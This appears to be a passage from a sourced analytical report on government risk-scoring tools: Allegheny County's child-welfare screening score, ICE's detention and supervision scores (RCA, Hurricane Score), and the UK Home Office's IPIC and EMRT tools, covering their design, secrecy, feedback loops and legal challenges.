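The tool's creators reply that such data can be justified if it makes the predictions more accurate. The Colorado model gives some reason to doubt that it helps much. That model used no disability data and fewer sources overall, but its AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.72 in Allegheny. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later removed than to one who was not.) The comparison is rough, because the Colorado model was trained on about 500,000 records and used on a different population. Still, a county that wants to use treatment or disability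 records should publish how much accuracy it would lose without them.

In its 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services answered critics in general terms and did not discuss the paper by Gerchick and colleagues. It argued that the alternative to the score is either unaided judgment or a checklist that staff fill in by hand, and that both have their own errors and biases. It cited a California study in which courts placed in foster care 75 percent of the children whom an algorithm rated "very high risk", compared with 50 percent of an equally large group identified by a manual tool. It also said that the concerns parents, lawyers and social workers raised in discussion groups did not appear justified, and pointed to the smaller racial gaps.

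Those gaps are good evidence against the prediction that the tool would make racial inequality worse, but they don't address the objection about poverty. The Allegheny evaluations mostly compare Black and white children, and the little evidence on income is less reassuring. Eiermann's *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* examined more than a million investigations in 121 counties and found that predictive tools reduced the number of confirmed maltreatment cases among Black and Hispanic children but increased it among high-risk and poor children. Some of that increase may be neglect that agencies used to miss, but the same pattern would appear if the tools drew more attention to poor families.

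The objection is weaker when an agency uses the data to offer help, since a mistaken offer does little harm. Allegheny County also runs a model called Hello Baby, which identifies families with newborns who might benefit most from extra support. *AI Mismatches* compares the two models and notes that Hello Baby needs only moderate accuracy to be useful.

### Who gets to see the score

The county is open with researchers but not with the families it scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that nobody outside the screening process sees the score, which excludes the parents, their lawyer and any judge who later decides whether to remove the child.

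There is a good argument for keeping the score from the investigator and the judge, because they should decide based on what the investigator found in the home, and a high score could prejudice them. This argument does not apply to parents. A mother who doesn't know that her score triggered the investigation by default has no reason to ask whether the county has confused her with somebody else or recorded an arrest that never happened. A court hearing may prevent the mistaken removal of her child, but it comes too late to prevent a mistaken investigation. Whether she has a legal right to notice and reasons at the investigation stage is a separate question.

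Parents appear to have had little part in the design. The outside participants named in the county's process evaluation were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) reports that the county spent four years on the project, with competitive bidding, an outside ethical review and six community meetings. At the meetings, presenters explained that the tool would use only data the county already owned. Someone who had gone to the county for addiction treatment might have wanted a say in whether the county used their treatment data to decide on investigations.

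The tool is still in use. In their 2026 article, Rittenhouse and colleagues describe the third version, introduced in July 2019, as the latest. Los Angeles County and several counties in Colorado have adopted similar tools. Oregon stopped using its own, and California's social services department dropped plans for one, both partly because officials worried about the effect on Black families or on racial equity more broadly. Racial gaps in Allegheny narrowed after the county adopted the tool, but Rittenhouse and colleagues caution other agencies against assuming they would get the same result, since much of the improvement seems to depend on the default and on how screeners worked before.

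## Detention and supervision scores in United States immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports non-citizens whom the United States government wants to remove. In early 2013, its officers across the country began using a computer program, the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), to help decide whether to detain people or let them stay at home during their deportation cases. Unlike Allegheny County, which let researchers study its score, ICE kept its scoring rules secret. It repeatedly rewrote them to match its enforcement policy.

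Immigration detention is a civil measure, not a punishment, and the Supreme Court has accepted it as a way to stop people from absconding or endangering others. Congress requires ICE to detain some people, such as those with certain convictions, regardless of their risk. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) explains that regulations require a case-by-case decision for most others. ICE can hold the person, set a bond of at least $1,500, or release them without payment. An immigration judge can reconsider the decision only if the detainee requests a hearing. Detainees often do this without a lawyer and may wait weeks for the hearing.

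Officials presented the RCA as a way to make these decisions consistent and base them on risk, and some advocates hoped it would reduce detention. For years outsiders could not check whether it did any of this. When Kate Evans, Robert Koulish and three colleagues requested the scoring rules in 2014, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, replied that it had no such records. They sued and eventually obtained more than 1,700 pages. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) uses these pages to reconstruct the scoring method and its changes up to 2016.

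### From an interview to a recommendation

An ICE officer starts by asking about illness, pregnancy, care of children and other reasons detention might be especially harmful. The program checks whether the law requires detention and then calculates one score for danger to the public and another for risk of flight.

The danger score comes mostly from criminal records. In the first version, the charge or conviction that brought the person to ICE's attention added two to seven points, depending on severity. Drunk driving and domestic violence added seven, the same as murder, even without a conviction. Other convictions also added points, usually fewer for older ones, and suspected gang membership added seven. A total of 0 to 4 meant low danger, 5 to 11 medium and 12 or more high.

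The flight score comes mostly from the interview, and ties to the United States lower it. In the first version, having a spouse or child who was a US citizen took off two points. Living with close family, staying six months at the same address and having a lawyer each took off one. Having no stable address added two points, and a final deportation order with no appeal pending added five. A low rating required a score of −5 or less, so a person needed several ties to get one. Scores from −4 to 1 were rated medium, and scores of 2 or more were rated high.

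A grid then turned the two levels into one of four results: release, detention with a bond, detention without a bond, or "supervisor to determine", which meant the program made no recommendation. When the program recommended a bond, it suggested $1,000 for each point of the two scores combined. The officer recorded whether he or she agreed, and a supervisor made the final decision. Supervisors had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation, but not for decisions the program had left to them. They saw the two risk levels and could choose to look up the facts behind them.

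ICE's figures from February 2013, soon after the national launch, compare the program's output with what supervisors decided.

| | Program's result | Supervisors' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detention without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detention with bond | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
| Supervisor to determine | 20% | |

The program recommended release for fewer than 1% of people. Supervisors released a larger share, presumably from the cases the program left to them, but they also refused bond far more often than it recommended. Overall, they overrode a quarter of its recommendations.

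Many of these overrides corrected a design fault that led the program to recommend bond for people in expedited removal, a fast-track procedure in which an officer can order deportation without a court hearing. Supervisors changed the recommendation to detention without bond, and ICE fixed the fault later in 2013. The second-largest group of overrides involved people with an arrest or conviction for drunk driving. In about 30 percent of those cases, supervisors rejected a recommended bond and chose detention without one. Some field offices automatically detained everyone with such a record, while others set a standard bond of $25,000.

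ICE also asked about illness and family, but in the early figures it still detained 63 percent of the people it had identified as vulnerable and could legally release.

### Changing the tool to fit the decisions

When officials often reject a tool's recommendations, either the tool or the officials may be wrong. An agency can investigate by tracking how many of the people it releases miss a hearing or commit a crime. It will learn little about the people it detains, a gap that criminal courts face too, but it can find out whether its low-risk ratings are reliable.

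ICE changed the tool to match what its supervisors were already doing. In a memo about the January 2014 revision, headquarters told field offices that the new scoring would fit ICE's priorities and its officers' actual decisions more closely. It expected fewer overrides as a result. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the weights and the changes to them, but received none. They also found no sign that ICE had adjusted the scores based on who later absconded or offended.

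The 2014 revision lowered the threshold for medium danger from 5 points to 4, and the threshold for high danger from 12 to 9. It also raised the score for a recent conviction for possessing drugs other than marijuana, from 2 points to 4. A person with one such conviction and no other record moved from low danger to medium, even though their record had not changed.

Some changes made the scoring more lenient. The 2014 version gave more credit for family ties and a settled home, and recommended release for people rated as low danger and medium flight risk. The next revision, in February 2015, stopped counting most traffic offences. Two such offences within five years had been enough for a medium danger rating, which was hard on immigrants in states that denied them driving licences.

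But after the 2015 revision, the flight score no longer reflected most evidence about flight. In November 2014, President Barack Obama had announced new priorities for deportation, which included people who entered the country illegally after 1 January 2014. ICE gave these people 14 flight points, and nine were now enough for a high rating. Illegal entry before that date added no points. The program also stopped counting whether someone had absconded before.

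The table applies each version's rules to a hypothetical man with no criminal record who crossed the border illegally in early 2014. He has lived at one address for a year with his wife and their American-born child, and nothing else in his interview affects the score.

| | First version | January 2014 version | February 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with close family | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Six months or more at one address | −1 | −3 | −1 |
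| Child is an American citizen | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Date of illegal entry | Not counted | Not counted | +14 |
| Flight score | −4 | −9 | 11 |
| Flight risk | Medium | Low | High |
| Result | Supervisor to determine | Release | Supervisor to determine |

If he had crossed a few months earlier, in late 2013, the 2015 version would have given him −3 points, a low rating and a recommendation of release. The earlier entry date would have counted for more than his home and family combined.

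ICE also changed the outcome assigned to each pair of ratings. In the next table, "bond" means detention unless the person pays, and "no bond" means detention unless the person persuades an immigration judge to allow release.

| Danger / flight risk | First version | January 2014 version | February 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low / low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low / medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
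| Low / high | Bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium / low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium / medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | No bond |
| Medium / high | Bond | Bond | No bond |
| High / low | Bond | Bond | No bond |
| High / medium or high | Bond | No bond | No bond |

By 2015 the program no longer recommended bond for anyone. An immigration judge could still set bond, but only after a wait. Judges had refused bond in about 54 percent of hearings since 2001, and the median bond they set was $8,000.

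ICE's treatment of drunk driving is further evidence that the weights reflected policy. The program added seven points for the offence in release decisions, but in decisions about how secure a facility a detainee needed, it replaced those points with the offence's ordinary severity rating, which was originally low. If drunk driving had made a person as dangerous as a murderer, ICE would have needed to account for that danger when choosing a facility too.

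Evans and Koulish conclude that the RCA recommended unconstitutional detention for hundreds of thousands of people. They argue that the government may hold people in civil detention because of danger or flight risk, but not because they are a priority for deportation. ICE might have replied that recent arrivals are more likely to abscond because they have weaker ties. This may be true, but the agency could have tested it, because the government knows who misses immigration hearings. Evans and Koulish cite research finding that the vast majority of newly arrived asylum seekers attended their first hearings.

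Secrecy also hid a plain programming error. The RCA treated a deportation charge for violating a protection order as grounds for mandatory detention, although Congress had not made it one. Evans and Koulish think this may have affected thousands of people. ICE did not give the RCA summary to detainees, their lawyers, or the immigration judges who reviewed its decisions, so none of them could notice the mistake.

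Chugh (2022) argues that risk assessment tools can improve due process for detained non-citizens. ICE's secrecy ruled out this benefit, but an open tool might provide it. A lawyer who learned that her client had received seven points for a charge that prosecutors later dropped could dispute those points.

### The end of release recommendations

In January 2017 President Donald Trump ordered immigration agencies to enforce the law against all removable non-citizens, and in February ICE told its officers to grant release "sparingly". On 5 June ICE removed the RCA's option to recommend release, so it could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE also cut referrals by two-thirds. After these changes, the RCA recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

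The same update changed the scores. According to *Petitioners' Memorandum of Law* (2020), a court filing by the New York Civil Liberties Union and a public defenders' office, ICE appears to have extended the 14 flight points to everyone who had entered without inspection, however long ago. The man who crossed in late 2013 would now have been scored as a high flight risk too. An email to field offices announced the update and stated that all the program's recommendations would now comply with the president's executive orders.

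Hausman (2025) found in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that releases, with or without a bond, then fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent.

Hausman used a regression discontinuity in time, a method that looks for a jump at the moment of a sudden change, to separate the effect of the software update from that of the new president's immigration policies. The people ICE arrested just after the update on 5 June 2017 were probably much like those it had arrested just before, and the executive orders were already months old. If officers had gradually become stricter or begun to arrest different people, the release rate would have drifted down over several months rather than dropping abruptly on the date of the update. The drop is therefore good evidence that the update caused officials to detain more people.

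Hausman could not separate the effect of the update's new flight scores from that of the missing release recommendation. The email may also have influenced officers, because it told them what their managers wanted. The data contained no demographic information, so he could not examine whether the change affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others.

Removing the release recommendation had a large effect because officers almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. They had rejected well over half of the release recommendations, but a person who received one still had a fair chance of going home. After the update, the program recommended detention for many such people, which left them almost no chance of release. Officers departed from detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and when they tried to release someone, their supervisors became more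 likely to overrule them.

Hausman cites research in which criminal court judges overrode more than half of recommendations to detain and 12 percent of recommendations to release. He suggests that ICE officers, by contrast, defer to detention recommendations because they lack judges' independence. An officer who releases someone against the program's recommendation has to justify the decision to a supervisor, who answers to the managers in control of the program.

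Kentucky's judges also responded when the legislature changed the recommendations attached to their pretrial scores, but the legislature did so by passing a law, which anyone could read and voters could object to. ICE changed detention policy nationwide through an internal software update. Unlike the Zhengzhou officials who gave red health codes to chosen depositors, ICE managers changed the rule for everyone, and they presented the change to their staff as compliance with official policy. Hausman suggests that agencies should make such policy changes openly, as they should any other.

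### The New York lawsuit

In the area covered by ICE's New York City office, release became rare even for people whom the program rated low risk. Judge Alvin Hellerstein summarised the plaintiffs' figures in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), a class action against the office. According to their complaint, ICE released "nearly half" of the low-risk people it arrested in 2013 and 2014, but around 2 percent between mid-2017 and September 2019. The NYCLU's web page on the case, *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, gives slightly different figures of about 47 percent from 2013 to June 2017 and 3 percent from then until September 2019.

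These figures show a much larger change than Hausman's, partly because they cover only low-risk people, who had the most to lose from the update. Hausman counted all decisions, including those about people who had little chance of release under any version. The New York comparison also covers several years, so it includes the effects of other changes in that period. Koulish and Evans examined 33,413 assessments from the New York office and found that officers had begun to depart from the program's recommendations in February 2017, four months before the update. The software therefore probably formalised and extended an existing shift there.

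The plaintiffs argued that the office had adopted a blanket policy of refusing release, breaching its duty to consider each person individually. On 30 January 2020, ICE arrested one of the plaintiffs, Jose Velesaca, who was from Ecuador and had post-traumatic stress disorder after an assault. He did not see an immigration judge until 24 February, and the judge refused him bond on 4 March. Another plaintiff, Abraham Uzategui, was from Peru and lived in New York with his wife and daughters. He had his first hearing two weeks after his arrest, and then had until 9 April to consult a lawyer and prepare a bond application.

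According to the complaint, immigration judges granted bond to about 40 percent of the people who reached a full bond hearing. This suggests ICE was detaining many people whom a judge would release, though it does not prove ICE was wrong about any one of them. Those who won their release had already spent weeks or months in jail and could have lost their jobs and homes in that time.

ICE denied having a no-release policy. At the end of March 2020, with COVID-19 spreading in New York, Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed and granted a preliminary injunction. The injunction barred the office from using practices "more stringent or onerous" than those it had applied before 6 June 2017. ICE asked him to replace this with a ban on denying release without an individual decision. He refused, calling the proposed wording "useless" because it did not address the unlawful conduct.

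The office nevertheless kept using the altered program. In November 2020 an ICE manager, Judith Almodovar, testified that officers still took its recommendations into account when deciding whether to detain someone. She did not know of any attempt to identify which practices had become stricter since June 2017. The office had added a worksheet on which officers recorded their reasons, but nobody was assigned to review the completed sheets. The plaintiffs' lawyers reported this testimony in the NYCLU filing of December 2020 and asked the court to order the office to return to the earlier version of the RCA. The parties later settled the case.

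Hellerstein had good reason to reject ICE's wording, because an officer can fill in a separate form for each detainee, and so appear to decide each case individually, while following a program that never recommends release. To change the outcome, a court also has to examine the program. But restoring the earlier version would have been only a partial remedy, because under its 2015 rules a recent arrival's date of entry outweighed his family ties.

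### The Hurricane Score

ICE also scored some of the people it did not detain. People in its Intensive Supervision Appearance Program live at home while their cases proceed, but must check in with the authorities, and ICE can monitor them with technology. Officers periodically review whether to tighten or relax supervision. From February 2019, they could consult a model called the Hurricane Score.

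According to *Hurricane Score*, an entry in DHS's 2025 inventory of AI systems, ICE trained the model on closed cases from the programme to learn patterns associated with absconding. During a review, an analyst or officer entered details of the person's supervision and behaviour, and the model returned a score from 1 to 5. A higher score meant a higher estimated risk of absconding. The variables included age and sex.

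The method was closely related to logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. The inventory entry gives no accuracy figures and does not match the five grades to probabilities. If absconding was uncommon, even a person graded 5 might have been likely to keep every appointment. Like other risk scores, the Hurricane Score could not show whether stricter monitoring would help.

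The design could also have created a feedback loop. A person who has to check in every week has more chances to miss an appointment than one who checks in twice a year, and electronic monitoring can record lapses that would otherwise go unnoticed. If the model counted those lapses, closer supervision could have raised a person's score. An officer who responded by tightening supervision again would have created more chances for a lapse. DHS has not disclosed which details the model used or how heavily it weighted them, so this risk is plausible but not established. ICE could have tested for it by comparing people with similar histories under different levels of supervision.

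DHS acknowledged in the inventory that a wrong score could lead to supervision that was too strict or too lenient. It said that, as a safeguard, officers treated the score as one of many factors. That may be true, and the Hurricane Score probably influenced officers less than the RCA did because it came without a recommended action. But officers were also free to reject the RCA's detention recommendations and almost never did. To show that the Hurricane Score was only one factor, ICE would need to publish how often officers changed a person's supervision in line with the score and how often they went against it.

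The person under supervision had no way to appeal, so a mistaken score of 5 could bring months of closer monitoring without any formal chance to correct it. DHS said that "law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance" precluded appeals, but did not specify which. ICE could not have changed a law by itself, but it might have overcome an operational limitation by assigning more staff.

DHS had retired the score by July 2026, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The deadline for federal agencies to put safeguards on high-impact AI systems or stop using them had passed about three months earlier. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment before publication. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, guessed that the score had not helped ICE as the agency intended.

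### What individual assessment still decides

In 2025 the Trump administration went beyond changing recommendations and adopted a new reading of immigration law. Under this reading, people who entered the country illegally count as applicants for admission even if they have lived there for years, and ICE must detain them without a bond hearing until their cases end. An individual assessment of danger or flight risk then has no bearing on whether they go free, even if they have the lowest possible score on both.

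Ricardo Barbosa da Cunha had lived in Massachusetts for two decades, was married with two children, and ran a small construction business when immigration agents arrested him and told him he could not have a bond hearing. Most courts have rejected the government's reading of the law behind such denials. *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) reported that hundreds of federal judges had ruled against the policy. Nine of the 11 federal appeals courts to consider it had done the same, according to *The Supreme Court Will Hear the Case* (The BL:UF, 2026). One judge at a First Circuit hearing asked how a person already inside the country could seek lawful entry (*Mandatory Detention Policy Questioned in First Circuit Hearing*, Bloomberg Law, 2026).

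On 1 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear Barbosa da Cunha's case. Its decision could determine whether the government may hold tens of thousands of people without access to bond hearings, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy* (2026).

A ruling for the government on the wording of the statute might still leave open the constitutional question of whether due process requires an individual hearing. A panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that it did for three men who had lived in the country for many years, and limited detention before a hearing to 90 days. The full court then took up the cases. In its 23 October opinion in *Rodriguez v. Vergara*, Judge Cory Wilson (2026) called the panel's deadline a "novel rule".

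The Supreme Court is also considering a case about people whom Congress requires ICE to detain because of certain convictions. Arthur (2026), in *SCOTUS to Hear 'Mandatory Detention' Case on Criminal Aliens in Removal Proceedings*, explains that an appeals court had ruled that they have a constitutional right to a bond hearing once their detention becomes unreasonably long. One of the two men in the case had been detained for seven months and the other for nearly two years, according to Scripps News' *Supreme Court to decide if migrants detained for months must receive bond*.

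The 2025 policy affects far more people than the 2017 software update did, but it has been much easier to challenge because detainees and their lawyers know the government's interpretation of the statute and can dispute it in front of a judge. In 2017 they could not see that the program had stopped recommending release, and the NYCLU had to sue for the data that revealed the effect in New York.

For now, individual assessment still affects release in two main situations. The new reading concerns people who entered illegally, so ICE and immigration judges should still weigh danger and flight risk for most people who entered lawfully, such as those who overstayed a visa. Where courts have rejected the new reading, long-term residents who entered illegally can still seek a bond hearing on danger and flight risk.

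Under the rules that Evans and Koulish obtained, the program used the danger score for people in mandatory detention only to recommend how secure a facility they needed. ICE was still using risk classifications for this purpose in August 2025, when it moved a detainee with a pending assault charge from a federal jail in Brooklyn to a county jail that could hold people in higher risk classes.

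## The UK Home Office's enforcement recommendations

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, also uses software to recommend action against individual migrants. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) suggests which case a caseworker should take up next and what step to consider. Officials use the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) to help decide how long people on immigration bail must wear a GPS ankle tag. Most of what outsiders know about these tools comes from redacted manuals and an impact assessment, which campaigners and lawyers spent years obtaining from the department. An earlier Home Office tool, used for visas, came close to being fully examined in court.

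### The visa streaming tool

From 2015 the Home Office used a program called the streaming tool to sort visa applications, partly by the applicant's nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the campaign group Foxglove asked the High Court to review whether this was lawful. According to Personnel Today, they argued that the tool divided applicants into three channels and that the fast one amounted to "speedy boarding for white people" from favoured countries.

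The Home Office stopped using the tool on 7 August 2020, before the court could rule. The department promised a redesign that would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, but its lawyers said this did not mean it accepted the allegations.

Foxglove's director, Cori Crider, also said that the tool contained "racist feedback loops". This kind of sorting could create a loop if refusals counted towards later ratings. Suppose 10 percent of applications from each of two countries have a serious flaw. Staff check the first country's applications thoroughly and find 80 percent of the flaws, but they check the second country's quickly and find 30 percent. They will refuse 8 percent of applicants from the first country and 3 percent from the second. A rating based on refusals would make the first country look nearly three times as risky, so its applicants would stay in the slow channel.

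The loop forms in this example even though every refusal is correct. It would be stronger if staff in the slow channel also became suspicious and refused sound applications. A department could avoid the loop by giving a random sample from every channel the same thorough check and basing its ratings on those results alone. No court examined how refusals affected the ratings, because the case ended early.

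### What IPIC recommends

IPIC applies what the Home Office calls business rules. Each rule includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions, and IPIC lists the matching cases in order of priority. Managers can then narrow the list to suit their current work. Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, reports in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* that the tool has ten filters, including location, and that staff can also filter cases by nationality.

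The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection and freedom of information law in the UK, that IPIC "is not trained" (quoted in the ICO's *Decision notice*, 2024). If that is right, IPIC makes no statistical predictions, because officials wrote its rules, as Israeli officials did for phone tracking, and nobody fitted them to past outcomes. As with Pasco's points, there is then no stated probability to check, but the Home Office could still test a rule by counting how often the step it recommended turned out to be lawful and possible.

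Outsiders cannot run that test, because the redactions hide most of the rules and filters and some of what caseworkers see on screen. The documents do show that IPIC uses a wide range of records, including a person's detention history, health and vulnerabilities. Some of the records link people to others who have been involved with the criminal justice system. Chicago's first list relied on similar links, which a person can have without doing anything wrong.

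Accounts differ on which decisions IPIC affects. The Home Office told the ICO that it did not use the rules for visa applications, decisions to order a removal or grant bail, or setting bail conditions. But according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, training materials refer to recommendations about bail conditions, "returns" (the department's word for deportations) and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, through which European citizens could stay after Brexit.

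Both accounts could be accurate. A program can recommend that a caseworker review someone's bail conditions without recommending what the conditions should be. The Home Office makes roughly this distinction when it says that IPIC only recommends which case to work on next, "so as to progress that case towards some form of conclusion". The ICO read the unredacted documents and accepted this.

The Home Office has a reasonable case for such a tool. The people on IPIC's lists are already subject to immigration control, and the department cannot deal with all of them at once, so it has to choose an order. Without IPIC, staff would spend time searching for the next suitable record and, according to the department, would consider the same factors by hand. A member of staff reviews every recommendation before any decision that affects a migrant, and a caseworker who accepts one still has to enter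 the action in a separate system before anything happens. IPIC's recommendations therefore do not take effect by default, unlike Allegheny County's high-risk protocol.

The choice of order still matters, because people at the top of the list may soon face detention or removal while those at the bottom may be left alone for years. A caseworker who reviews each file carefully can prevent unjustified action against an individual, but cannot see whether the list as a whole selects one nationality more than another.

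### Accepting takes less work than rejecting

Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* lists separate IPIC manuals for managers and caseworkers. A caseworker opens a recommendation, looks at the information about the person and decides whether the proposed action is appropriate. The caseworker has to give an explanation only when rejecting the recommendation, and has longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

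Explaining a rejection takes time. Suppose a caseworker handles 40 recommendations a day, thinks ten of them are wrong, and needs three minutes to explain each rejection. Rejecting all ten adds half an hour of work that accepting them would avoid. Caseworkers with a backlog will be tempted to accept recommendations they doubt. Explaining a rejection also opens the caseworker's reasoning to a manager's criticism, which accepting a recommendation does not.

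The Home Office could defend requiring caseworkers to explain rejections but not acceptances. If caseworkers keep rejecting recommendations for the same reason, designers can use their notes to find the faulty business rule. Requiring an equally long note for every acceptance would take up much of the time the tool is supposed to save. But the department could also ask for a brief reason for each acceptance, perhaps by having caseworkers mark a fact in the file that justifies the action, which would at least require them to find one.

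The effect of the different time limits is harder to judge. A caseworker has longer to change a rejection to an acceptance than the reverse, which probably affects the final totals. Privacy International argues that the limits push staff towards acceptance, but a cautious caseworker might be more willing to reject a recommendation knowing that the rejection is easy to undo. The separate data entry also gives staff a second chance to stop after accepting.

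The Home Office says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptance or rejection. This is a useful safeguard, but it does not show how often staff accept recommendations, and even the acceptance rate would not show whether IPIC changes decisions. The invented figures below describe two offices with the same acceptance rate.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
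| Caseworkers accept the recommended action | 95% | 95% |
| Caseworkers would choose that action without a recommendation | 93% | 70% |
| Difference the recommendation makes | 2 points | 25 points |

In Office A, caseworkers would mostly have made the same decisions without the tool, while in Office B it changes about a quarter of the outcomes. To find out which office it resembles, the Home Office would need to hide the recommendation in a random sample of cases and record what caseworkers decide from the file alone. To measure the effect of the screen design, it could require one randomly chosen group of caseworkers to explain both acceptances and rejections and another to explain only rejections, then compare their acceptance rates.

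Neither experiment would show whether the extra acceptances were mistakes. To find out, experienced reviewers would have to decide a sample of the same cases again without knowing the recommendation. The Home Office checks its data and rules once a year by examining a random sample. This check could reveal a rule that picks out the wrong records, but it would miss a caseworker who accepts every recommendation unless the sample includes caseworkers' decisions.

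Privacy International's published argument is based on the design of the screens and the guidance to staff, not on a measured change in decisions. It gives good reason to suspect that staff accept the recommendations too readily. The suspicion is more plausible because ICE officers almost never rejected their own program's recommendations to detain, though they worked under different managers and rules.

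### A harm score for people on tags

The EMRT has a more direct effect on people's liberty. People on immigration bail live outside detention under conditions, which can include wearing a GPS ankle tag at all times. The Home Office reviews each tag every quarter, and the usual alternative is a "non-fitted device", which still tracks the person's location. People who carry one must submit biometric information several times a day, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*.

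The tool can calculate a "harm score", which sets the minimum time a person must spend on the ankle tag. At the quarterly review, it can also recommend keeping the tag or moving the person to the other device. The reviewer may accept or reject this recommendation but, according to Privacy International, has little discretion beyond that. The disclosed documents include three review forms, whose titles refer to people who stay on the tag, people suitable for the other device and people already using it, but not to ending the tracking.

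It is unclear whether the harm score is a statistical prediction. The Home Office has said the EMRT works in much the same way as IPIC, which suggests a fixed table of points. But the public descriptions omit the score's inputs and weights, and give no estimate of how often people with a given score go on to cause harm. The score may instead rate how serious a past offence was. Without knowing what the score measures, a person on a tag could not tell what kind of evidence would count against it.

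The score also seems to leave the least room for human judgment. Privacy International says that the score determines the total time a person spends on both devices, and argues that this part of the process is a fully automated decision. The Home Office's assurance that staff review every recommendation was about IPIC, so it does not address the objection that the score fixes the length of tagging before any reviewer looks at the case.

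Staff used the EMRT for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023. If each person had one review a quarter, the tool was affecting roughly 1,900 people at a time. Making its recommendations easy to accept could have helped some of them, because a reviewer who agrees without much thought to remove an ankle tag gives that person more freedom. The overall effect depends on how often the tool recommends each option and which recommendations reviewers would otherwise have questioned.

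The tool may also count technical failures against people. Privacy International found signs of an unpublished policy that treats any period when a tag loses contact as a breach of bail, and says that the EMRT uses these periods to assess compliance. A flat battery could then help to keep someone on the tag, which would give the battery more chances to go flat. ICE's Hurricane Score may have had a similar feedback loop. The Home Office could prevent this by having someone check the cause of each lost signal before it is counted against the person.

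The department did not assess the EMRT's effect on privacy separately, but relied on its assessment of IPIC on the grounds that the two tools have similar functions. That may be true of the software, but an error in IPIC, which puts files in order, has very different consequences from an error in the EMRT, which helps decide how long the state records a person's movements.

### The fear that migrants would game the system

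In October 2023 a requester, apparently acting for Privacy International, asked the Home Office for IPIC's impact assessment, its training materials and the information it gives caseworkers. The department released a redacted assessment but withheld the training materials and the caseworker information. It released redacted manuals on 1 October 2024, after the ICO served it with a formal notice demanding a response to the complaint.

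The Home Office argued that people who knew how IPIC filtered cases could make sure their own received "extremely low priority". It added that the filters might reveal unannounced enforcement operations. The requester replied that people can know what a program recommends without knowing how to obtain a different result. To do that, a migrant would need to know which factors count and how much, and be able to change them.

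On 11 November 2024 the ICO upheld the redactions. The Home Office had to show only that disclosure "would be likely" to harm immigration control, and that this harm outweighed the public interest in openness. It gave the ICO examples of the harm, which the ICO found convincing but could not publish without revealing the redacted information. The ICO had also upheld an earlier refusal to disclose the criteria for investigating suspicious marriages.

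The argument about gaming is strong for some of this information and weak for the rest. If a missing passport lowered someone's priority for removal, publishing that rule would give people a reason to lose their passports. But nobody can change their date of birth to move down the list. If the rules gave lower priority to people who report to the authorities on time, publishing them would encourage the behaviour the Home Office wants. A list of the actions IPIC can recommend would be almost useless to someone trying to avoid them. The department could have released that list and withheld only the criteria that people can manipulate.

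The Home Office also said its staff weigh the same factors when they work by hand. This makes the risk of gaming more credible, since the criteria would matter with or without the program. But it also means the argument about gaming would justify keeping almost any guidance on enforcement priorities secret, whether or not a computer applied it.

Secrecy makes errors harder to correct. Privacy International points out that Home Office records have listed thousands of people under the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. Even if its rules are correct, a tool that applies them to a wrong record will recommend action against the wrong person, and a caseworker who looks only at that record may see no reason to reject the recommendation. The ICO suggested that individuals could ask for the data held about them, but people are unlikely to do so if they have never heard of the tool.

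Corrections went badly in another Home Office system. In October 2024 the department replaced a border database with one called Helios, and staff could no longer amend records themselves. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) reports that in the first ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer act on them. Staff were also told to leave personal information out of error reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting. Inaccurate data led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks.

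### Privacy International's complaint

The requester had also argued that migrants needed the withheld information to exercise their rights over their own data. The ICO set this argument aside because it concerned data protection law rather than the exemption from disclosure. On 18 August 2025, Privacy International raised the issue under data protection law in a complaint to the ICO about both tools.

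Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that the Home Office gave people too little information, had no clear legal basis for the processing and reused data collected for other purposes. People on tags received inconsistent information about the EMRT, and people subject to IPIC received none. The complaint also argues that human review was so weak that some decisions may have been fully automated, which the law restricts. Privacy International wants the ICO to order the department to stop using personal data in both tools, or at least to make the tools comply with the law.

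After the same group complained earlier about tagging, the regulator formally warned the Home Office for failing to assess how intrusive continuous tracking was, especially for vulnerable people. In its 2024 decision on IPIC, however, the regulator accepted the department's statement that the tool does no profiling and makes no automated decisions. The requester in that case had asked why the Home Office considered the tool to be profiling with a significant effect on people, which suggests that the department had described it that way in one of its own documents.

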